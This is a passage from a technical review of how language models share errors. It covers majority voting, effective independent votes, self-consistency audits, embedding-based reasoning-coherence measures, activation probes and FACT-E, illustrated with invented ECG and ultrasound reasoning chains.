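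How often two models are both wrong depends on their error rates p₁ and p₂ and on the correlation r between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model has an error rate of 0.2, the probability that both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.16r, where r is the correlation between their errors. The 12 per cent in the example therefore means a correlation of 0.5. The formula doesn't cover whether the models choose the same wrong option.

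### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60 per cent, close to the two in three assumed above. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

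More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. On the first leaderboard, the wrong answers of two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy matched about 13 percentage points more often than those of two average models, while having the same developer added only 2 points. On the second, developer and architecture mattered more than accuracy. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and that better models may choose these more often. The errors that remain in an accurate model may also fall on questions with unusually plausible wrong options. The pattern means that two strong models can be a worse check on each other than their accuracy suggests, but it doesn't prove that models are becoming alike in general.

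Errors are more strongly correlated in forecasting, though this result needs more careful interpretation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 (average 0.77). Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

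This measure exaggerates shared misjudgement because every model's error is calculated from the same outcome. Three forecasters who all give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads have identical errors on every toss, though none has misjudged the coin. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a common fault.

### The effective number of votes

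Correlation also limits what a panel gains from extra members. Record each model's result on a question as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let σ² be the variance of this number. If every pair of n models has an error correlation of r, the variance of the panel's average is

σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent models would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

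m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as 3/2.54, or about 1.2 independent votes. Spiro puts the figure at about 1.3. As the number of models grows, the number of independent votes approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so adding more such models could never bring the total above about 1.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. People disagreed on many of the pairs, so some "errors" are debatable. Even on the 179 pairs where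 at least 80 per cent of the people chose the same label, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 votes.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models from eight families on image questions and found that they behaved like 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters.

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Their estimated effective number was about 2.6, yet the panel did better than any single judge in it. Kohli's panel had nearly as many effective votes but did no better than its best member.

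A deeper limitation of the formula is that it uses only correlations between pairs of models. In an invented example, two panels of three models (A, B and C) answer four yes/no questions.

| Question | Wrong in the first panel | Wrong in the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both panels, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one. The correlation between any two models is therefore 0, and the formula gives three full votes. Yet each panel has only one unanimous answer, which is right in the first panel and wrong in the second.

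*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, with three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail together. Chen tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them were wrong on the same 17 (5.2 per cent). A statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 per cent. Some of the 17 may be grading errors, since Chen used automatic answer matching and acknowledges that it can penalise wordy models.

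Question format made a large difference. Chen gave models 79 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, once with four options and once without. With options, at least one model was right on every question. Without them, all the models got the same 10 questions wrong. In a large pool, some model will pick the right letter by luck, so multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model can really answer. A free-text diagnosis is more like the format without options. Chen's count of 10 includes every question that all the models got wrong, whether or not their wrong answers matched.

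### The limits of majority voting

If a system can return only an answer that one of its models gave, its accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions that at least one model gets right. Majority voting often falls well short of this limit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of them, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

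Manrique and colleagues attribute the poor result to correlated errors. Differences in the models' accuracy probably contributed too, since the vote gave a model with an accuracy of 0.577 the same weight as Gemini. The vote would have come fifth among the 15 models, about 10 points above their average. Voting could therefore still help someone who doesn't know which model is best, and finding that out requires questions with known answers.

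Other studies also find that voting rarely beats the best member. In Kohli's main test, the panel scored 72.0 per cent and the best judge scored 71.8. On two similar datasets, the panel was 6.5 and 2.5 points behind the best judge. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On the harder of two sets of questions, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member.

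Related models can also outvote a better one. In Bugaud's tests, the best model was right but a majority with correlated errors was wrong on 1.5 to 6.5 per cent of the questions. Holding a vote within each family, then giving each family a vote, raised accuracy on those questions by 18 to 26 points. Because such questions are uncommon, the gains over whole datasets were much smaller, at most 2.5 points with Bugaud's best method.

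### Ding's audit of self-consistency

Repeated samples from one model are even less independent than answers from different models. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between the errors of separate samples from the same model, so together they count as at most 1.25 independent votes, no matter how many are drawn.

Ding's audit of July 2026 tested whether self-consistency identifies correct answers. 53 graduate students ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They drew 50 samples per question in each run, 265,000 in total. Ding then computed the rank correlation between self-consistency and whether the most common answer was right, which is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they always rise together. The correlation was positive for every combination of model, prompt and benchmark,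 but the lowest was 0.20 and the highest only 0.59.

The table shows four of the six conditions. High agreement means that at least 80 per cent of the samples gave the same answer.

| Model | GPQA: most common answer right | GPQA: high agreement | GPQA: wrong despite high agreement | Rank correlation, GPQA | Rank correlation, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
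| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, was the most consistent on GPQA but no more accurate than mini. Its high-agreement answers were wrong 48 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 52 per cent for all its answers. The remaining answers must have been wrong about 65 per cent of the time, so agreement was somewhat informative, but a hospital could not have relied on it. Agreement was far more useful for mini with written reasoning, where high-agreement answers were wrong 28 per cent of the time and the rest about 62 per cent.

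Many of these errors persisted across runs with different prompts. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every student's run on 28 per cent of the GPQA questions, so taking more samples would not have exposed those mistakes.

Ding also checked whether the models were consistent about the content of an answer or only about its letter. The check used 48 GPQA questions, each with its options in the original order and in two random orders. Mini chose the same content in all three orders on only 35 per cent of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56 per cent. Both models also chose D only about 15 per cent of the time, whatever its text. After shuffling, Mini's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 per cent and GPT-4.1's from 46 to 39, but with so few questions, chance could explain much of this. A bias against D alone would not cause such a drop, because the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters. A system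 that reorders the options between samples, as suggested earlier, should count agreement on content instead of letters.

In a smaller check, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 of the same questions. The expected rates below account for each model's tendency to pick some wrong answers more often than others.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Observed rate | Expected by chance |
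|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 48 to 63 per cent of the questions. These figures imply that between 34 and 45 per cent of the answers it shared with Haiku or Sonnet were wrong, as were between 21 and 27 per cent of those it shared with Opus. Agreement between models from different companies was therefore weak evidence that an answer to these questions was correct, though the samples are tiny.

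The audit has other limitations. Nobody recorded which versions of GPT-4.1 the students used. Ding repeated part of the work with known versions and again found GPT-4.1 more consistent than mini at equal accuracy, but the difference in rank correlation was small and could be due to chance. The students may have shared code, and some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key. The main study also leaves out models trained to reason at length. In Chen's tests, the best model correctly answered 91 per cent of a set of GPQA questions in multiple-choice form, so the 48 per cent error rate should not be applied to the strongest recent models.

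### Why models share mistakes

Researchers often suspect that models share errors because most developers draw heavily on the same public internet for training data. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. None of the studies above trained otherwise similar models on separate data, which would test the idea directly. Spiro found that the models' biases across five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed. This is consistent with the models having learned the biases from human writing, but five topics are too few to rule out chance.

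Shared misconceptions are better documented, at least as a pattern. Models converged on particular wrong answers in the Colombian law questions, the leaderboards and Ding's cross-provider check. Kohli's judges shared a tendency to flag contradictions where people saw none. It is less clear why so many models give the same wrong answer, though shared data may be part of the reason.

Models do have biases toward particular answer letters, but these are probably not the main cause of their shared errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* reports that the largest common pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, stayed with the answer letter when the options were reordered. Most of that pattern came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Kohli reversed the order of the labels, the panel's effective number of votes barely changed, from 2.18 to 2.15,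 but asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation of their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

Some apparent errors come from faulty questions. All 15 models failed the same five Colombian law questions. Manrique and colleagues judged one of them ambiguous, another dependent on contested doctrine and a third unanswerable without a document that the models did not receive. Another question, which only one model got right, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Nobody has established what share of correlated errors such faults explain. They matter most on hard benchmarks, where strong models make few other mistakes.

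Vision-language models also share a tendency to neglect the image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* gives examples in which three independently trained models confidently chose the same wrong answer while ignoring it. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens. Some vision-language models also share a language model. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Llama model with vision and the related text-only Llama model gave the same wrong answer on 97 per cent of the text questions that both got wrong. A hospital that used both to read an ECG report would gain almost nothing from the second model.

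### What agreement is still worth

Agreement is still useful evidence. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same label, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent when at least one differed. Unanimity is not proof, because the unanimous labels were still wrong about 9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. But the gap between the two accuracy figures is large enough to help decide which answers to check first.

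The Colombian law results support this too. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. Unanimous answers were therefore right at least 95 per cent of the time, even if the models chose the same wrong option on all five. But unanimous answers covered at most a third of the questions.

Agreement can also reduce computation. In a simulation on Ding's data, stopping as soon as a clear consensus appeared used 60 per cent fewer samples, about 20 per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. Stopping early does little harm even when the consensus is wrong, because further samples would usually have repeated the mistake.

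Users can sometimes find shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave pairs of models two opposite claims, exactly one of which had to be true. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. For example, two models reading an ECG might each accept "the rhythm is regular" and "the rhythm is irregular". The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because that looks the same as a correct answer. On three datasets, between 8 and 37 per cent of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and the check could prove an error in only 2 to 11 per cent.

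### Choosing models that fail differently

Combining answers from different models can work better than combining repeated samples from one, if the models are about equally accurate. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three from the best single model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the mixed group and 0.80 for the single model, and the mixed group's accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points higher. On competition mathematics, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

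Picking models from different developers is the easiest way to seek diversity, but the results are mixed. In SynthAVE, errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel's effective number of votes from 2.2 to 1.9.

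Even a real drop in error correlation may do little to reduce the errors that models share. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal states. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

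The formula at the start of this section shows why. If two models are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate at which both are wrong from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting both error rates to 15 per cent lowers that rate to 6.8 per cent. A more accurate second model can therefore be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

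Comparing models' errors on questions with known answers seems a more reliable way to tell whether they make the same mistakes than going by their names. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the original judge than one from the same family. Replacing the judge helped most, by 10 points, when the new arrangement's errors overlapped least with the judge's. The gain was only 3 points when they overlapped most, though the experiment covered just six arrangements. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) selected models by how much information their combined answers gave about the correct answer. Its group of five had an error rate of 16.3 per cent, compared with 17.0 per cent for the five most accurate models.

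*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tried to predict diversity from how differently models appear to generate their answers. In groups of five models that scored high on this measure, all five were wrong on 0.39 fewer questions per hundred than in random groups of similar ability. The high-scoring groups also converged on the same wrong answer slightly less often, but that difference could be due to chance. It seems possible to choose diverse models in advance, but the gains so far are small.

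Giving the models different evidence might help more. If a nurse has swapped two electrodes, every model that reads the ECG receives the same faulty input, regardless of its training, but a model that reads the ultrasound report is unaffected. That model can check the ECG reading only where the two tests bear on the same question. The studies above gave all their models the same input, so they do not show how much separate evidence would reduce shared errors.

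## Measuring the coherence of a reasoning chain from its text

Comparing answers cannot reveal a mistake that every model or sample repeats, but reading the reasoning behind the answer sometimes can. A cardiologist, for example, might notice a false statement halfway through the chain. Automatic coherence measures replace this expert review with a quick calculation. They convert each step into an embedding and compute how similar the steps are, without access to the model's internals or further calls to it.

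### Four kinds of measure

Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, define several such measures for omnimodal models, which accept text, images, audio and video. All of them use cosine similarity with the same rescaling as HetMedAgent's conflict score:

s(x, y) = (1 + cos(x, y)) / 2

For a chain of m steps r₁ to r_m, smoothness is the average similarity of adjacent steps:

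smoothness = Σ s(rᵢ, rᵢ₊₁) / (m − 1)

HetMedAgent's coherence signal is 1 minus the same average, computed without the rescaling. Density compares every step with every other step, so it also falls when a chain drifts gradually from one subject to another:

density = Σ s(rᵢ, rⱼ) / (m(m − 1)), over all i ≠ j

Convergence measures movement towards the final answer a. It combines the average closeness of the steps to the answer with the difference between the later and earlier halves of the chain:

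convergence = 0.6 × average s(rᵢ, a) + 0.4 × (later half − earlier half + 1) / 2

Here "later half" and "earlier half" stand for the average similarity to the answer in each half.

Grounding compares the steps with the input instead. It needs an embedding model that puts text, pictures and sounds in the same space, so that a sentence about a barking dog lies near a recording of one. The grounding of a step is its similarity to the closest image, sound or video v in the input:

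grounding of step i = max s(rᵢ, v)

Ghinassi and colleagues use both the average and the maximum over the steps. They leave the question out of the comparison because a step could otherwise score well by repeating it.

### Two invented chains

The chains below show what these formulas can miss. The ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, and 62 per cent is normal.

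| | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The ultrasound shows an ejection fraction of 62%. | The heart tracing shows atrial fibrillation. |
| Step 2 | An ejection fraction of 62% is severely reduced. | The ultrasound shows an ejection fraction of 35%. |
| Step 3 | A severely reduced ejection fraction points to heart failure. | For patients with both, the guideline recommends a beta-blocker to slow the heart. |
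| Answer | Heart failure | Start a beta-blocker |
| Cosine of steps 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3 | 0.90, 0.82, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Cosine of each step with the answer | 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.72 |
| Smoothness | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Density | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Convergence | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Chain A scores higher on all three measures because all its steps are about the ejection fraction, although its second step is false and its answer depends on that step. Chain B is sound, but it has to move from a tracing to an ultrasound to a guideline. With these similarities, HetMedAgent's coherence signal would be 0.14 for chain A and 0.50 for chain B, which would make chain B's total uncertainty 0.12 higher than chain A's.

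Grounding would not help much. The false step is about the same organ and measurement as the ultrasound image, so its embedding could lie close to the image's. The guideline step in chain B is correct, but it would lower the average because it doesn't correspond to any image or recording.

### Negations, numbers and direction

Adding "not" to the false step in chain A would make it true, but that word often barely changes an embedding. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. This is a single example, but *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) also found that most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple negation test.

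Embedding models have similar trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 models averaged 54 per cent on a retrieval test that depended on numerical details, where guessing would give 50 per cent. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that for 19 of 24 models, the similarity between embedded quantities followed their spelling more closely than their actual size. For example, 62 differs by one digit from both 32 and 61, but only 32 would be a reduced ejection fraction.

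Movement towards the answer has a different weakness, because chains also move towards wrong answers. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) tracked how similar the growing text of a mathematical solution was to the correct answer. The similarity generally rose in both correct and incorrect chains and separated them poorly. Some chains also show little movement to measure. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that the first step is already very similar to the final conclusion. Early commitment isn't a reliable sign of a correct answer either. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) cut chains off at different points and had the model complete them from there. Some models kept reaching the same wrong answer from very early cut-off points, and chains with correct answers were not always more stable.

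Coherence in a stricter sense does seem to carry some information about whether the final answer is right. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) labels each step separately for relevance, coherence (whether it follows from the earlier steps) and correctness. Among solutions that contained errors, those with only relevant and coherent steps were more than twice as likely as the others to reach the right final answer. But when the final answer was wrong, the steps still scored higher on average for relevance and coherence than for correctness. These labels also describe logical connection, which cosine similarity captures only in part.

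### The effect of chain length

An irrelevant step in the middle of a chain affects two adjacent pairs. Those are the only pairs in a three-step chain, but they are 2 of 19 in a 20-step chain, where the same fault hardly changes the average. The average also depends on how the chain is divided into steps. Splitting step 2 of chain B into two sentences with a rescaled similarity of 0.95 would raise smoothness from 0.75 to 0.82 if the other similarities stayed the same, even though the reasoning would be unchanged.

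A chain with only one step has no pairs of steps, so the formulas for smoothness and density divide by zero. Ghinassi and colleagues' implementation gives such chains the maximum score of 1, so a model that writes one sentence and an answer counts as perfectly coherent. This affected 0.07 per cent of the chains from one of the two models they tested and 16.5 per cent of those from the other. Treating the measure as missing would be safer, since a single step provides no evidence about how steps fit together.

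### The UNO-Bench study

Ghinassi and colleagues tested their measures on UNO-Bench, a set of 3,730 questions. Of these, 1,000 are about audio, 1,480 are about images or video, 1,000 are multiple-choice questions that combine sound and vision, and 250 are open questions that combine them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5 each gave six sampled answers to every question. A language model grouped the answers by meaning, and the system returned the answer with the most votes. Another model split the reasoning into steps, about five per chain, and a third, with 3 billion parameters, computed the embeddings.

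The chain measures do not replace self-consistency in this study. They reweight its votes. If c is a chain's score on one of the measures, the confidence in an answer is

confidence = sum of c over the chains that give this answer / sum of c over all six chains

Suppose four chains answer "violin" with scores of 0.92 and two answer "viola" with scores of 0.88. The confidence in "violin" is 3.68/5.44 = 0.68, compared with 0.67 for self-consistency. Swapping the scores would lower it only to 0.66, while moving one vote would change it by about 0.17. Scores on these measures lie close together, so the number of votes affects the confidence much more than the scores do.

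If all six chains give the same answer, the confidence is exactly 1, whatever their coherence and grounding scores. This happened on 30 per cent of Gemini's test questions and 35 per cent of MiniCPM's. The scores therefore can't lower the confidence even if the model made the same mistake in all six chains.

The table shows AUROC by question type for Gemini and the average AUROC over the four types for both models. Answer dispersion is the average distance of the six answers' embeddings from their centre, and it doesn't use the reasoning.

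| Signal | Audio | Sound and vision, multiple choice | Sound and vision, open | Vision | Gemini average | MiniCPM average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.451 | 0.563 | 0.633 | 0.723 | 0.593 | 0.656 |
| Smoothness | 0.455 | 0.562 | 0.688 | 0.731 | 0.609 | 0.656 |
| Density | 0.436 | 0.541 | 0.656 | 0.737 | 0.592 | 0.654 |
| Convergence | 0.452 | 0.546 | 0.646 | 0.736 | 0.595 | 0.652 |
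| Average grounding | 0.482 | 0.558 | 0.671 | 0.731 | 0.610 | 0.659 |
| Maximum grounding | 0.435 | 0.558 | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.592 | 0.658 |
| Answer dispersion | 0.665 | 0.543 | 0.589 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.576 |
| UMPIRE | 0.632 | 0.555 | 0.616 | 0.527 | 0.583 | 0.657 |

With Gemini, the chain measures averaged between 0.592 and 0.610, compared with 0.593 for self-consistency. With MiniCPM, the differences were even smaller. A second embedding model, with 7 billion parameters, gave similar averages but changed which measure ranked first. The chain measures helped most when there were few answers per question. In a test with MiniCPM on all the questions together, a score chosen from the five measures raised AUROC from 0.597 to 0.628 with two answers per question, but only from 0.646 to 0.656 with ten.

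Among the chain measures, smoothness had the largest gain over self-consistency, from 0.633 to 0.688 on Gemini's open questions about sound and vision. But the methods did not always score the same answer. On 139 of these 250 questions, two or more answers tied for the most votes, and each method broke the tie in its own way. When Ghinassi and colleagues had every method score the answer that self-consistency returned, smoothness fell from 0.698 to 0.644 on the same split of the data, while self-consistency had 0.638. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from returning different answers rather than from better confidence estimates for the same ones.

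Those different answers did not make the system more useful either. Averaged over all rejection levels, accuracy on the open questions was 52.0 per cent with smoothness and 52.4 per cent with self-consistency. AUROC can rise without any benefit if the tie-break returns more wrong answers on questions where confidence is already low.

### Controls for agreement, overlap and the input

Every chain measure contains the vote count, so Ghinassi and colleagues held agreement constant by comparing right and wrong answers only between questions with the same number of votes for the returned answer. Self-consistency cannot rank such questions, so its AUROC is 0.5 by construction. With MiniCPM, the AUROC of smoothness on open questions about sound and vision dropped from 0.727 to 0.601. With Gemini, the AUROC of average grounding on vision questions dropped from 0.732 to 0.575. Across the four question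 types, smoothness averaged 0.533 with Gemini and 0.539 with MiniCPM.

These figures slightly understate how well the measures perform on disputed questions, because the comparison includes unanimous ones, where every chain measure produces a tie. Even so, the evidence for smoothness was clear in only two of the eight combinations of model and question type. The chain contains only a little information beyond the vote count.

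The measures also overlap heavily. Within a question type, the confidences based on them had an average rank correlation with one another of 0.91 for Gemini and 0.94 for MiniCPM, so combining them adds little new evidence. Ghinassi and colleagues interpret the measures as capturing one quantity, the regularity of the chain in embedding space. The correlations don't fully establish that, because the confidences also share the vote count. When the vote is unanimous, they are all exactly 1, even if smoothness and grounding would rank the chains quite differently. Correlations between the raw scores would be a better test.

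To test whether grounding depends on the actual input, the study replaced each question's media with those of another question of the same kind, and repeated this 200 times. It scored the grounding of the whole response because the embeddings of single steps were no longer available. The grounding score had an average AUROC of 0.540 for Gemini and 0.525 for MiniCPM with the right media, and 0.512 and 0.498 with the wrong media. The score responds to the content of the picture or recording, but it is close to chance even with the right media.

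After the grounding scores went through the vote formula, the effect of the right media shrank to about 0.006, within the range of chance. The formula divides by the total, which cancels whatever the six answers have in common, so the confidence is the same whether all six are poorly grounded or well grounded. A system meant to catch a model ignoring the image would need to use the grounding score directly, alongside the vote share.

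### Why agreement pointed the wrong way on audio

On audio questions, Gemini's self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.451, so answers with more votes were slightly more likely to be wrong. All the chain measures were also below 0.5 because they depend on the votes. MiniCPM's self-consistency reached 0.724 on the same questions. Ghinassi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of Gemini's answers caused the problem, not the embeddings.

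The paper's other figures suggest that the grouping of the answers may be faulty. The calibration results imply that Gemini's answers to the audio questions were right about 83 per cent of the time. But on 601 of the 1,000 questions, two or more groups of answers tied for first place. If the tied groups contained different answers and only one could be right, a random tie-break would be right at most half the time, and overall accuracy could not exceed about 70 per cent. The grouping model probably put equivalent answers into separate groups, or else the marking accepted several different answers.

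Answer dispersion, which does not use the groups, had an AUROC of 0.665 on these questions. Adding two dispersion measures to the combined chain score raised Gemini's average AUROC from 0.601 to 0.643, mostly by improving the audio result. Ghinassi and colleagues recommend testing every signal on a small labelled sample for each modality before using it to escalate cases. Checking a few dozen of the answer groups would also help, since faulty grouping would undermine every score based on votes.

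### Predicting errors from internal activations

Some methods try to judge whether a step is true instead of whether it resembles the steps around it. In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and Hong (2026) use the activations of a model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. They gave a model a question, the steps so far and a next step that was either true or false. For each head, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish true steps from false ones. The best probes were up to 85 per cent accurate, in both text-only and vision-language models.

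For their preprint, Chen, Hu and Hong (2025) took the true steps from existing worked solutions and had GPT-4o write the false ones by adding errors of calculation, logic or common sense. The multimodal set contained about 27,000 training examples. A probe trained on such pairs may partly learn to distinguish GPT-4o's style from that of the original solutions, and a model's own mistakes may be less obvious than deliberate errors.

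The full predictor combines the most informative heads into one confidence value. On four sets of text questions, its AUROC was between 0.891 and 0.937 with Llama 2 13B. These high figures measure confidence in final answers rather than in individual steps, and each question came with one correct and one incorrect answer prepared in advance. On one of the four sets, the answer's probability alone scored slightly higher (0.949 against 0.937).

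Chen and colleagues also used the predictor to guide the reasoning. At each step, the model proposes several continuations, and the system keeps the one with the highest average of predicted confidence and token probability. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five text datasets or four image datasets. A process reward model is a separate model trained to score each step.

| Model | Ordinary chain | Self-consistency | Process reward model | Activation predictor |
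|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (text) | 49.6 | 52.7 | 51.2 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B (text) | 75.3 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
| LLaVA 7B (images) | 34.9 | 32.9 | 39.7 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA 13B (images) | 36.4 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (images) | 65.2 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

The predictor has the best average in every row, but its lead nearly vanishes for the strongest vision-language model. On ScienceQA, one of that model's four datasets, accuracy fell from 86 to 82 per cent. The informative heads in LLaVA were distributed much like those in Llama, the text-only model it is built on. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the signal comes from the original language training. If so, the predictor may be better at detecting that "62 per cent is severely reduced" contradicts medical knowledge than at detecting that the image shows a different number. It also requires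 access to activations, which closed models do not provide.

### Testing whether one step supports the next

Another approach is to corrupt individual steps in the chain and measure how far the model's confidence in its answer drops, as Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) do in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They found that steps beyond 70 to 85 per cent of the chain's length had little effect on the answer, or even a negative one. A similarity measure gives these late steps the same weight as the others, although the answer may not depend on them.

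Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, test the links between steps. Their method works as follows:

1. Cut a chain of L steps after step i and keep the first part.
2. Have the model write a new second part that contains a deliberate error, such as a wrong operation, a swapped concept or a contradiction.
3. Ask the model which second part follows better from the first, the original or the corrupted one.
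4. Repeat this for every cut and every type of error.

The faithfulness score F is the share of comparisons that the original wins:

F = wins for the original / ((L − 1) × number of error types)

The same model writes both versions after the same opening, so its bias toward its own style should largely cancel out. FACT-E multiplies F by a second score, C, which is the model's average confidence that the chain leads to the correct answer. In a hypothetical case with four steps and two types of error, there are six comparisons. If the original wins five of them, F is 5/6, and if C is 0.9, the final score is 5/6 × 0.9 = 0.75.

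In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find a side of a right-angled triangle. A correct chain scored 0.998. Another chain used almost the same words but took the wrong side as the hypotenuse, and scored 0. The two chains would probably have had similar smoothness. In a second example, a chain reached the right value for a power of 1 but included an irrelevant remark about raising numbers to the power of 0, and scored 0.596.

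Sun and colleagues used the score to choose among several chains for the same question. The table shows the resulting percentage accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The light version tests only three random cuts per chain.

| Model | Single chain | Self-consistency | FACT-E, full | FACT-E, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78.7 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5 | 93.2 | 94.8 | 90.3 |
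| Qwen3-14B | 93.2 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 94.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.2 | 51.1 | 54.1 | 52.2 |

Across these and two other text benchmarks, the full version was more accurate than self-consistency in eight of twelve cases and the light version in ten. There is no obvious reason for testing fewer cuts to work better, so differences of a few points here may be due to chance.

FACT-E takes much more computation than comparing embeddings. With five steps and five types of error, the full version needs 20 corrupted continuations and 20 comparisons for a single chain. Winning these comparisons shows only that the original chain is better than deliberately damaged versions of it. A model that misclassifies an ejection fraction of 62 per cent as severely reduced may still rate chain A above every corrupted alternative. Sun and colleagues tested the method only on text and did not report an AUROC, so its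 ability to flag wrong answers cannot be compared directly with that of the measures in the UNO-Bench study.

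## Whether a model's judgement of its own reasoning predicts a correct answer

Prompting the model to assess its own work takes one extra call per chain, whereas FACT-E needs dozens. But "self-reported coherence" can refer to four different things, which relate to correctness in different ways.

| What the model does | What this could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| States its confidence in the answer | Which answers are more likely to be wrong, if the figure follows the real error rate | Errors that the model repeats when it checks itself |
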